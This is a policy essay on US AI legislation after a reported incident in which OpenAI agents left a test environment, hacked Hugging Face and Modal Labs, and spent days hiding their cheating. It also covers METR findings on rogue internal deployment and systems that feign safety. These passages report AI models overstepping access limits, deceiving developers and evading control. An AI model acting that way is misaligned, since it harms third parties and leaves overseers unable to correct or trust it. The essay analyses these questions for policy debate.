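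The laws already in force fitted the attack badly, since lawmakers had to guess in advance what an accident would look like. In California, developers must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Painter testified that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it. In Europe, the reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

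### From July to December

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 23 July, members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents.

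A second burst of activity came in mid-September, after a week of public warnings from AI experts and executives. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cited those warnings and "rogue collusive AI agents". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy was preparing a kill switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. No vote followed. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

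On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The same day at the White House, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump described as "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

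A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the next day. Hawley, its chairman, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots", meaning harms short of catastrophe that might move people to act in time. A witness from the security firm Dragos described a human attacker who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed, but a city without water would have been a far more visible harm than stolen code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports Senator Andy Kim's concern that companies may never disclose many such incidents.

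The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on 2 December, a month after Democrats won both chambers. Its Democratic members promised investigations and new rules once they took control in January, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

Nearly five months of hearings have so far produced no statute, which resembles the aftermath of Three Mile Island, another incident that did little visible damage. It is too early to tell whether a statute will follow, since the Coal Act came 13 months after the Farmington mine disaster and the Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

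### The kill switch bill and the incident it cites

Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the AI Kill Switch Act "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", referring to the Hugging Face attack and a June dispute over two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu thought the government needed a clearer power than export law gave it.

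The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order them to restrict the model or shut it down. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Covered incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage.

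However, the U.S. House draft counts these events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a covered incident. The government could answer that the test ended when the models left the closed environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". A drafter who had the attack in mind would surely have settled this point, so the gap is further evidence that the draft came before news of the attack.

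### Three federal proposals

By early December the debate in Congress had moved on to three broader proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
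| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety rules | No binding standards | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can order emergency halts |
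| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

SAFE goes furthest on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which describes the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. Evaluators would also test models before developers use them inside the company. The government could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds. Hashim, who favours strong rules, thinks this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill's main weakness, he notes, is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

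All three bills need Republican support, or at least President Trump's signature, to pass unchanged, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### How much of this is older than the attack?

The attack influenced the FRONTIER Act least. The bill's core comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the first FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, has the date 21 July in its file name. OpenAI confirmed its role in the attack that same day, so the sponsors can hardly have designed the bill around it.

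MONITOR's central idea, a licence for advanced models, goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI argued for one and Hawley and Blumenthal put licensing into a legislative outline. The Trump administration had also moved towards a similar system before the attack. In June the President ordered federal reviews of the most powerful models before their release (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's approach.

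SAFE has the most provisions that look new. Its safety frameworks and incident reports resemble those in the state laws, but its liability rule and its tests before internal deployment closely fit the attack. Liability rules had lost support after the veto of SB 1047, so their return is some evidence that the attack influenced the bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". SAFE's limits on the pace of development probably have another origin. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds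 directly to that statement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

The idea of a mandatory off switch is older too, since SB 1047 included one in 2024. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on in September was already a year old. It would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". Few safety bills treat both runaway models and damage to jobs as incidents, as this one does.

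The bills' treatment of state AI laws may be what has changed most since June. The June draft would have overridden those laws for three years, and Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that this made an otherwise good framework worse than nothing. The July bill would have blocked only new state laws on certain subjects, such as incident reporting and outside audits. By December all three proposals left stronger state laws alone. The attack made it harder to defend weakening the only American laws on frontier AI. But the election also reduced Democrats' need to bargain with Republicans who wanted a single national rule.

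Washington had already been alarmed earlier in 2026, before the attack. According to Bullock, officials who had dismissed the dangers of AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April. No accident had happened yet, so they were reacting to what they feared might come, as with avian influenza. The attack gave supporters of regulation a real example to cite and probably added the liability rule, but most of the other proposals were already in circulation.

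### The case against new safety law

Opponents most often raise competition with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at the September hearing, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar argument. Some Democrats share the worry, including Senator Gary Peters, who said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". But Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

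Gallego's reply is reasonable but incomplete, because China could restrict what agents do in public and still race to build more capable models. The objection is strongest against SAFE's power to limit capability growth, which could cause American companies to lose their lead if China did nothing similar. It is much weaker against incident reporting, which takes up little of a developer's time, and against better security, which would also make it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model.

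Others fear that regulation would hold back innovation or be out of date when it arrived. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked at the December hearing how useful a rule could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. SAFE's 18-month delay supports his concern. But his argument applies more to detailed technical standards than to a general power to stop a dangerous model, which the government could use on a system nobody had imagined when Congress passed the law. On innovation, supporters of the Kill Switch Act counter that companies with reliable controls will be able to release products faster.

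Burlison also wants the government to enforce existing law first, as does Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank. Chilson told the committee that people had designed the test environment, set the goals and supervised the runs, so the law could require them to take reasonable care. OpenAI's account supports him, since its staff saw warning signs and let the test continue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed in September that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply. He still wanted new legislation because he expected years of confusing court decisions without it.

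Criminal law is the hardest to apply. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent to enter a computer without permission, and in many of the reported attacks nobody had asked the agents to break in. A federal appeals court also complicated matters on 4 August, in a dispute over Perplexity's AI shopping agent. It found that a customer who sends the agent to Amazon's website is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). OpenAI could not easily use that defence over Hugging Face, because it was running the agents itself. But a developer whose customer's agent broke into a hospital could try it, and the customer could say he never told the agent to break in.

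## Would AI law written for job loss leave catastrophic and misalignment risks uncovered?

None of the job bills before Congress would have stopped OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face, and none of the safety bills would keep a clerk in work. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe conclude that a Congress preoccupied with jobs would neglect the greater danger. Their argument has four premises:

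1. Legislators have limited attention, and jobs would take most of it.
2. Legislators write laws with tools suited to the harm that prompted them.
3. The tools for job loss act on employers, incomes and the adoption of AI, not on how developers build and test models.
4. Grave risks can arise while a developer is building a model or using it internally, before AI has cost many people their jobs.

A job-loss law won't cover catastrophic risk if its tools are designed for job loss and don't reach AI development. That alone is no reason to oppose such a law, because Congress could pass a separate safety law. The worry that Congress would neglect catastrophic risk therefore depends on the claim about attention, and whether it could safely deal with jobs first and catastrophic risk later depends on the claim about timing.

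### Would jobs take up all the attention?

*AI Policy & Labor Politics*, an early 2025 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest case that job loss could crowd out other AI risks. Leicht gives three reasons why job loss tends to dominate any issue it touches. First, voters notice it, because the news covers unemployment figures and people know when a friend is laid off, and AI could make it more noticeable by affecting many occupations and places at once. Second, voters care about it a great deal, since job security influences how they vote. Third, politicians are used to promising to protect jobs, so the message comes easily to them.

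Leicht had seen a small example of this at the White House that January, when technology executives announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. The executives promised enormous scientific advances, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. Leicht expected that any cause without a clear link to employment, including safety, would get fewer headlines and bills.

Both kinds of bill advanced in 2026, which counts against a strong version of this prediction. Casar, Kelly and Wyden offered job bills between August and October. The number of safety bills also grew in those months, and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce another within a week. The two kinds of bill mostly go to different committees, so they need not compete for the same members' time until they reach the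 floor.

But Leicht was predicting what would happen once people were losing jobs to AI in large numbers, and unemployment in November was 4 per cent. Introducing a bill also takes a member of Congress little effort. Floor time is much scarcer, and the evidence there fits his prediction better, though not in the way he expected. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly take only one action on AI before the midterms, a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. That left no room for action on job losses or catastrophic risks.

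Attention can also grow. According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), AI was gaining importance with the public faster than any other issue. By 2026 Leicht himself was describing several trends that reinforced one another. He told ChinaTalk in an interview that parts of the government were becoming aware of AI's uses in hacking while populists in both parties were starting to target AI. If voters' fears for their jobs lead more legislators to learn about AI, some may also take an interest in model testing.

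Leicht has also warned that anger over job losses might not produce strong regulation. He points out in *AI & Jobs* that the people most exposed to AI are office workers, city dwellers and the young, who lean Democratic. Republicans have also tied themselves to the AI companies and can campaign on the construction jobs that data centres bring. If he is right, jobs could make AI a partisan subject, and a safety bill that needs votes from both parties could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. This is a more plausible reason for safety to be neglected than a lack of attention, since Congress can hold hearings on two subjects in a week but can seldom pass a bill that one party opposes.

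### Do legislators keep to the tools that suit the harm?

The American laws on job loss described earlier paid for training and benefits or required notice, which supports the claim that a law's tools match the harm that prompted it. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 support a weaker version of that claim, since each disaster shaped only a few provisions. A bill that starts with jobs could therefore come to include rules on frontier AI, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act already covered both.

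Some tools might also serve several purposes. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, addressed a feud between people who fear future catastrophe and people who care about harms that AI is already doing, including harms to workers. They listed measures that both groups could support:

- more AI expertise in government;
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do;
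- independent auditors, with a public body to oversee them as one oversees financial auditors;
- a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate;
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management;
- clear liability for developers of unreasonably dangerous systems.

A regulator with these powers could examine both a biased hiring tool and a model that can write malware. The measures are much less useful against job displacement, because auditors and courts look for systems that malfunction or do unreasonable damage. A model that does a clerk's work well would pass the audit and give nobody grounds to sue. Arnold and Toner are right that present and future failures of AI share common ground, but job losses caused by software that works well mostly fall outside it.

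### What would each tool do to catastrophic risk?

Layoff disclosure would barely change catastrophic risk. The state would learn from a notice that a company has already adopted AI, usually a model released months earlier, but not what the model's developer is building now. The federal research hub in the AI Workforce PREPARE Act might help slightly more, by bringing in government staff who understand the technology.

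Retraining laid-off workers would also have little effect on catastrophic and misalignment risks, because it doesn't change how anyone tests a model. Tax credits for teaching employees to use AI could raise these risks very slightly by bringing developers more customers and revenue.

Unemployment benefits have no direct effect on AI development either, but they could have a political one. Trade Adjustment Assistance may have mattered mostly because it helped free-trade laws pass Congress. Generous benefits could likewise weaken opposition to AI and let developers move faster. That might be good for workers overall, but it would slightly raise catastrophic and misalignment risks unless Congress also passed safety rules.

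At Casar's starting rates, a tax on tokens would hardly slow AI adoption. Casar's formula counts the tokens that a company's models process, and the tax's effect on research depends on whether that includes tokens the company uses for its own experiments. If it does, the tax would be the only job measure here that covers internal use. If it doesn't, the tax would make internal use slightly cheaper compared with sales. The tax could also make the government reluctant to stop a dangerous model, since the revenue would pay the wages of people in public jobs.

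#### Limits on adoption

Leicht also expected politicians to turn to stronger measures, such as guarantees against dismissal, oversight requirements that slow adoption, and outright bans on using AI for certain tasks. These would lower one kind of risk, because a misaligned model can do less damage if people still run the hospitals and power stations.

But some people who fear catastrophe argue that limits on applications would shift computing power and skilled staff from serving customers to research, where they think the danger lies. Suppose a developer uses 60 of every 100 chips to serve customers and 40 for research. If a law cut customers' use by a third, the developer could move 20 chips to research and do 50% more of it.

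The lost sales would also leave the developer with less money for chips the following year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which is used to build models that bring in more revenue. By his figures, the revenue of the leading companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Adoption limits would therefore probably speed up research at first and slow it down later, unless investors made up the lost income. The early speedup matters more to people who think the danger is a year or two away, and the later slowdown to those who think it is a decade away.

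#### Moratoria on data centres

Among these tools, a moratorium has the best chance of lowering catastrophic risk because it limits the supply of computing power. Voters have approved too few local bans to do that, though Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach*, thought local opposition might grow into a national movement. A national moratorium could lead some developers to build abroad, where American regulators would have less say over security.

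It would also leave existing data centres running, and developers can make better models with the computing power they already have by improving their methods. But it would still slow them down over time, because they need computing power to test new ideas.

Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* gives a more basic reason to doubt that job politics would leave AI development alone. It imagines an economy that grows quickly while jobs disappear, where voters furious at being shut out of the boom may stop it from arriving. Retraining would hardly satisfy them. The job tools in bills now before Congress don't reach development, apart from the possible tax on internal tokens. It is much less certain that this would hold for laws written with unemployment at 15 per cent, as the limits on machinery in the industrial codes of 1933 suggest.

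### Could the danger come before the job losses?

The best evidence on timing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any increase was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

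METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main index, which combines scores on many tests, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on these tests in one year as in the previous two.

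METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it could do so soon.

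The figure of two is approximate, since other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, so the results may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The redactions don't obviously favour either side. Anthropic did not pay METR, which judged that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

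This progress happened inside one company and required no layoffs anywhere, which is the important point for a legislator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to calculate how much AI must be helping the researchers. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

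Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress on methods rises with the square root of the work done. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much work. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The four-to-nine range depends heavily on the equal weighting, and would fall to about three to five if researchers' work counted for two-thirds. On any of these figures, AI could transform the work of one company's researchers without changing the national unemployment rate.

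Faster research is not itself a catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single year's change in test scores is weak evidence for such a forecast. Still, the SAFE AI Act, the bill that would regulate internal use most directly, would delay most of its measures by 18 months, which is longer than the year in that extrapolation.

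There is also direct evidence of danger from internal deployment (a developer's use of its own models inside the company, before or without public release). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. A few weeks later, when unemployment had barely moved, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) confirmed, also got into the systems of another technology company, Modal Labs.

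Developers may also keep their strongest models to themselves. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover such a system.

#### The reply that developers must sell

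Developers need enormous sums for computing power, and Todd's cycle suggests that much of the money comes from customers who pay for AI because it does useful work. On this view, a company can't reach a truly dangerous model without first selling many less dangerous ones, and those sales would lead to job losses. Legislators would then see the job losses first and have time to act on catastrophic and misalignment risks.

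This expectation is reasonable for revenue but weaker for jobs. A programmer who uses an AI subscription to write twice as much code brings the AI developer income without anyone being dismissed. Employers take years to reorganise around a new technology, whereas an AI developer can use a new model in its own research the day the model is ready. Investors also pay for computing power before the sales arrive. Selling AI guarantees that the public will see it become more capable, as happened in 2026, but not that unemployment will rise before a model becomes dangerous.

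Mass job loss could still come before grave danger. If Anthropic's true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, or if the remaining parts of AI research prove hard to automate, ordinary office work could be automated first. The evidence shows only that grave danger could come before mass job loss, not that it will, but that possibility is enough for the neglect argument.

### Two cases

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write software for its own engineers. The model needs data it doesn't have, so without being asked to, it breaks into a university's servers and copies private research. Nobody is hurt.

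Suppose an insurer replaces 2,000 claims handlers at one site with a well-tested model. The model makes fewer mistakes than they did and never acts outside its instructions. The insurer pays $10 million a year for it.

| Measure | Internal model breaks into a university | Safe model replaces 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| WARN Act and state disclosure rules | No effect | 60 days' notice; in some states, a statement about AI |
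| Casar's tax | At most, a small tax on the tokens used | About $300,000 a year at the starting rate, enough for five public jobs |
| Wyden's benefits | No effect | Ordinary benefits, and up to 26 more weeks for those who retrain |
| California's SB 53 | No report for loss of control, since nobody was hurt | No effect |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A report within 15 days and a possible shutdown order | No effect |
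| MONITOR Act | Probably no approval needed, since the model is unreleased | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use, and liability for the damage | Tests, which the model passes |

The job measures do almost nothing for the university. The safety measures do nothing for the claims handlers, because the insurer's model is working as its developer and customer intended and there is no misalignment to detect. The two thousand dismissed workers are only about a thousandth of a percentage point of the American labour force, so their dismissal would not trigger Wyden's longer benefits or Casar's higher tax rates. Even the laws written for job loss would give them little beyond notice and a few months' income.

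Safety law also covers the university's case poorly. California would not be notified under its rule on loss of control, and MONITOR's approval system is designed for releases. The Kill Switch Act might not apply either if the model had been in a test. Of the bills in the table, only SAFE would require anyone outside the company to examine the model beforehand. So a law prompted by an accident could also leave internal deployment uncovered if its drafters thought mainly about products.

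### The case for putting workers first

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that livelihoods are the neglected concern, because AI safety research has concentrated on misuse and extinction. It says the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of human agency and economic dignity at work. It cites a study by Demirci and others, which found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT came out, and posts for making images fell by 17 per cent after image generators did. Those figures come from freelance work, where clients can switch to software quickly, so they don't contradict the studies that found no mass displacement. But they do show that AI has already harmed some people, whereas an AI catastrophe has not yet happened.

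Hazra and colleagues want support for displaced workers, payment to people whose writing and art developers use for training, and a wider range of voices in AI policy so that the industry doesn't capture it. They also criticise companies for rushing models out without enough testing. A law that followed their advice closely would reduce some safety risks as well as address job losses, because companies would test models more and release them more slowly.

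Their most interesting argument is that job loss could itself help cause a catastrophe. Citing work by Kulveit and others, they suggest that replacing human labour could weaken people's control over society. Governments and companies now have to give some weight to what people want, partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI did most of the work, people's influence could shrink, and humanity might gradually lose control without any single accident.

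If this is right, policies for job loss differ in more than cost. Benefits replace a worker's income but not the bargaining power that came from being needed. Limits on adoption would preserve some of that power, and so would agreements like those of the Atlantic dockworkers. This is a reason to count job law as partial protection against one kind of catastrophic risk, which would develop over years. Job law would offer little protection against a model that gets out of a developer's control next spring.

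Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea of catastrophic risk "from AI". They study disasters such as Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In their account, people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, but organisations failed to act because of deadlines, money or a culture that discouraged bad news. They object to talk of hypothetical future inventions when it draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. One of their examples is a medical algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them.

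The attack on Hugging Face fits Kroll and colleagues' account well, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let the test continue. But it also shows that their conclusion is too broad, because a developer running thousands of agents on its own network is a real system, with staff working under deadlines, and the risk of losing control of those agents is no longer hypothetical. Their work is more useful as a criticism of the safety bills. They argue that testing a component cannot establish that the whole system is safe, and the three main proposals in Congress rely heavily on testing models. Rules about who may stop a test, and what happens to an employee who reports a danger, would answer their criticism better.

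### Critics of both kinds of law

Others expect either kind of law to do more harm than good. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) opposes the heavy-handed regulation that some members of the new Congress want. He notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and hopes this will lead to modest rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

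From this point of view, a gap in the statutes isn't necessarily neglect. Courts can already apply negligence law to a developer whose model breaks into a university, and a bad statute could be worse than none. Limits on adoption are the clearest example, because they would delay useful products and might move computing power into research. Strict licensing could protect the largest developers from smaller rivals who can't afford the paperwork. Hazra and colleagues, whose political position is very different, also warn about this kind of capture.

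These objections are weaker against rules that would just let the government see what AI companies are doing. A court can award damages after a break-in, but it can't tell legislators how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving. The public knows about Anthropic's acceleration because the company invited METR in and decided what METR could publish. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That check would have helped show whether spare computing power goes into riskier research.

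Congress could get some of this information without passing a law. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and a subpoena could give members the unredacted report. It wouldn't need the president's signature, and a committee could issue it while other members worked on unemployment benefits.

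## Should those who fear catastrophe count on accidents or on anger over jobs?

People who want governments to stop dangerous AI research don't yet have the votes. Some hope an accident will win those votes, and others think anger over lost jobs is more likely to. In 2025 the journal *Philosophy of AI* published a debate between the two sides. Both wanted a long-lasting ban on research into more powerful AI, which would go much further than the main bills before Congress.

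### Using an accident to win a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI powerful enough to destroy it. One possibility is that people ban the research that would lead to such systems and keep the ban in place for thousands of years. The paper names three obstacles to such a ban. There is no general agreement that AI threatens humanity's survival. Governments and companies want the benefits of stronger systems. Developers are in a race, so any that stopped would still face the risks created by its rivals.

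An accident could help with the first obstacle by convincing people of the danger. It could also help with the race by giving governments a Schelling point, an option so obvious that rivals can settle on it with little negotiation. For example, if a particular ability of an AI system caused the accident, governments could all ban it.

An accident would persuade people only if they saw clearly that AI caused it and believed that developers couldn't have avoided it by adjusting the system. Small accidents are likely but persuade few people, while an accident big enough to persuade nearly everyone is much less likely. A near miss might be enough if people believed how close it had come to disaster.

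Cappelen and colleagues therefore propose "accident leveraging", working to raise the chance that an accident, once it happens, leads to a ban. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system that would have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research, and a few years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing an accident can thus make a later catastrophe more likely. They add that this doesn't make it wrong to prevent any given accident, since doing so may hardly change the chance of a ban and would spare the victims.

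Cappelen and colleagues say that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences beforehand, because liability is less likely to prevent the accident. A supporter of accident leveraging might therefore oppose the MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress that most people who fear catastrophe would presumably welcome.

Their historical examples are also weaker than they look. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 ended passenger travel by airship, but aeroplanes were about to take over ocean routes. Nuclear construction in the United States stalled for decades after Three Mile Island, but power companies had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and they could burn coal and gas instead. Customers had a substitute in both cases, whereas frontier AI has no close substitute. That makes it more like the car, which Cappelen and colleagues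 acknowledge has not been banned even though crashes kill over a million people a year.

### Using anger over automation instead

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) accept that a ban may be necessary but doubt that accidents will bring one about. If an AI system kills a few people, the companies that profit from it can call the cause a fixable glitch. If it nearly kills everyone, people may no longer be able to regain control. A misaligned system could also pretend to be safe until it was strong enough not to need to, so there may be no accident at all.

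They would rather rely on unrest over rapid automation, and their argument has five steps:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find or train for other jobs. Some don't bother to retrain, because they expect AI to take the next job too.
2. Unemployment makes people angry and radical, as it did the Luddites.
3. Because the shock is fast and comes from outside, workers in different countries see that they have the same problem. If jobs disappeared slowly, many workers would blame themselves for failing to keep up, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions.
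4. Unions demand limits on AI, perhaps with support from small businesses and employers' organisations that also stand to lose.
5. Governments agree to freeze AI at a level that can't threaten more jobs. This also protects humanity from the stronger systems that might have destroyed it.

The plan is attractive because a union member can support the freeze without believing that AI could kill everyone. Mass unemployment is also harder to dismiss as a glitch than an accident is.

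But if the plan needs a fast and painful shock, anything that softens the shock weakens the plan. Sterri and Skjelbred accept this, and say it might mean supporting faster automation in the short run and opposing policies such as labour protections, taxes on AI use and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. By this reasoning, someone who fears catastrophe should hope that Congress rejects both Casar's tax and Wyden's longer benefits.

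The history of trade policy partly supports Sterri and Skjelbred. When almost nobody received the assistance promised to workers in 1962, the AFL-CIO turned to restricting imports, so the lack of help increased the demand for limits. But their argument requires workers' anger to lead to limits, and here it led mainly to more compensation.

### Is it ethical to let people lose their jobs for this?

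Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "at the very least, ethically dubious". Besides harming workers, mass unemployment could make a catastrophe more likely. Some skilled people who lose their jobs might use AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who won't cooperate with other countries on a ban. Instability could also raise the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

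They argue in their defence that society already lets employers replace workers with machines if they follow basic procedures such as giving notice. People accept this largely because automation makes nearly everyone better off in the long run. They say deliberately exploiting accidents is closer to terrorism.

An employer who automates a job can argue that cheaper goods will eventually benefit nearly everyone. Campaigners who sped up automation to get AI banned couldn't use that defence, because they would impose the losses on workers and then cut off much of the later gain.

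The strategy would also be hard to carry out honestly. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that nobody could credibly lead workers against AI after doing nothing to prevent automation. They imagine some people in the AI safety movement speeding up automation while others build alliances with unions. A union that found out would have good reason to end the alliance. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether such a plan could stay secret, and publishing it in a journal presumably made that harder.

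One alternative is to slow automation and campaign for a ban by other means. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a coalition against AI is hard to build before workers feel threatened. They also argue that a ban on using AI would let research continue, and that much stronger systems would then arrive all at once when the ban ended. This second point is reasonable and applies to any limit on adoption that leaves developers free to keep building.

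Sterri and Skjelbred also consider the objection that AI will become dangerous before it has replaced enough people to cause a revolt. They answer that developers must sell products to pay for research, but this is a better reason to expect early revenue than early layoffs.

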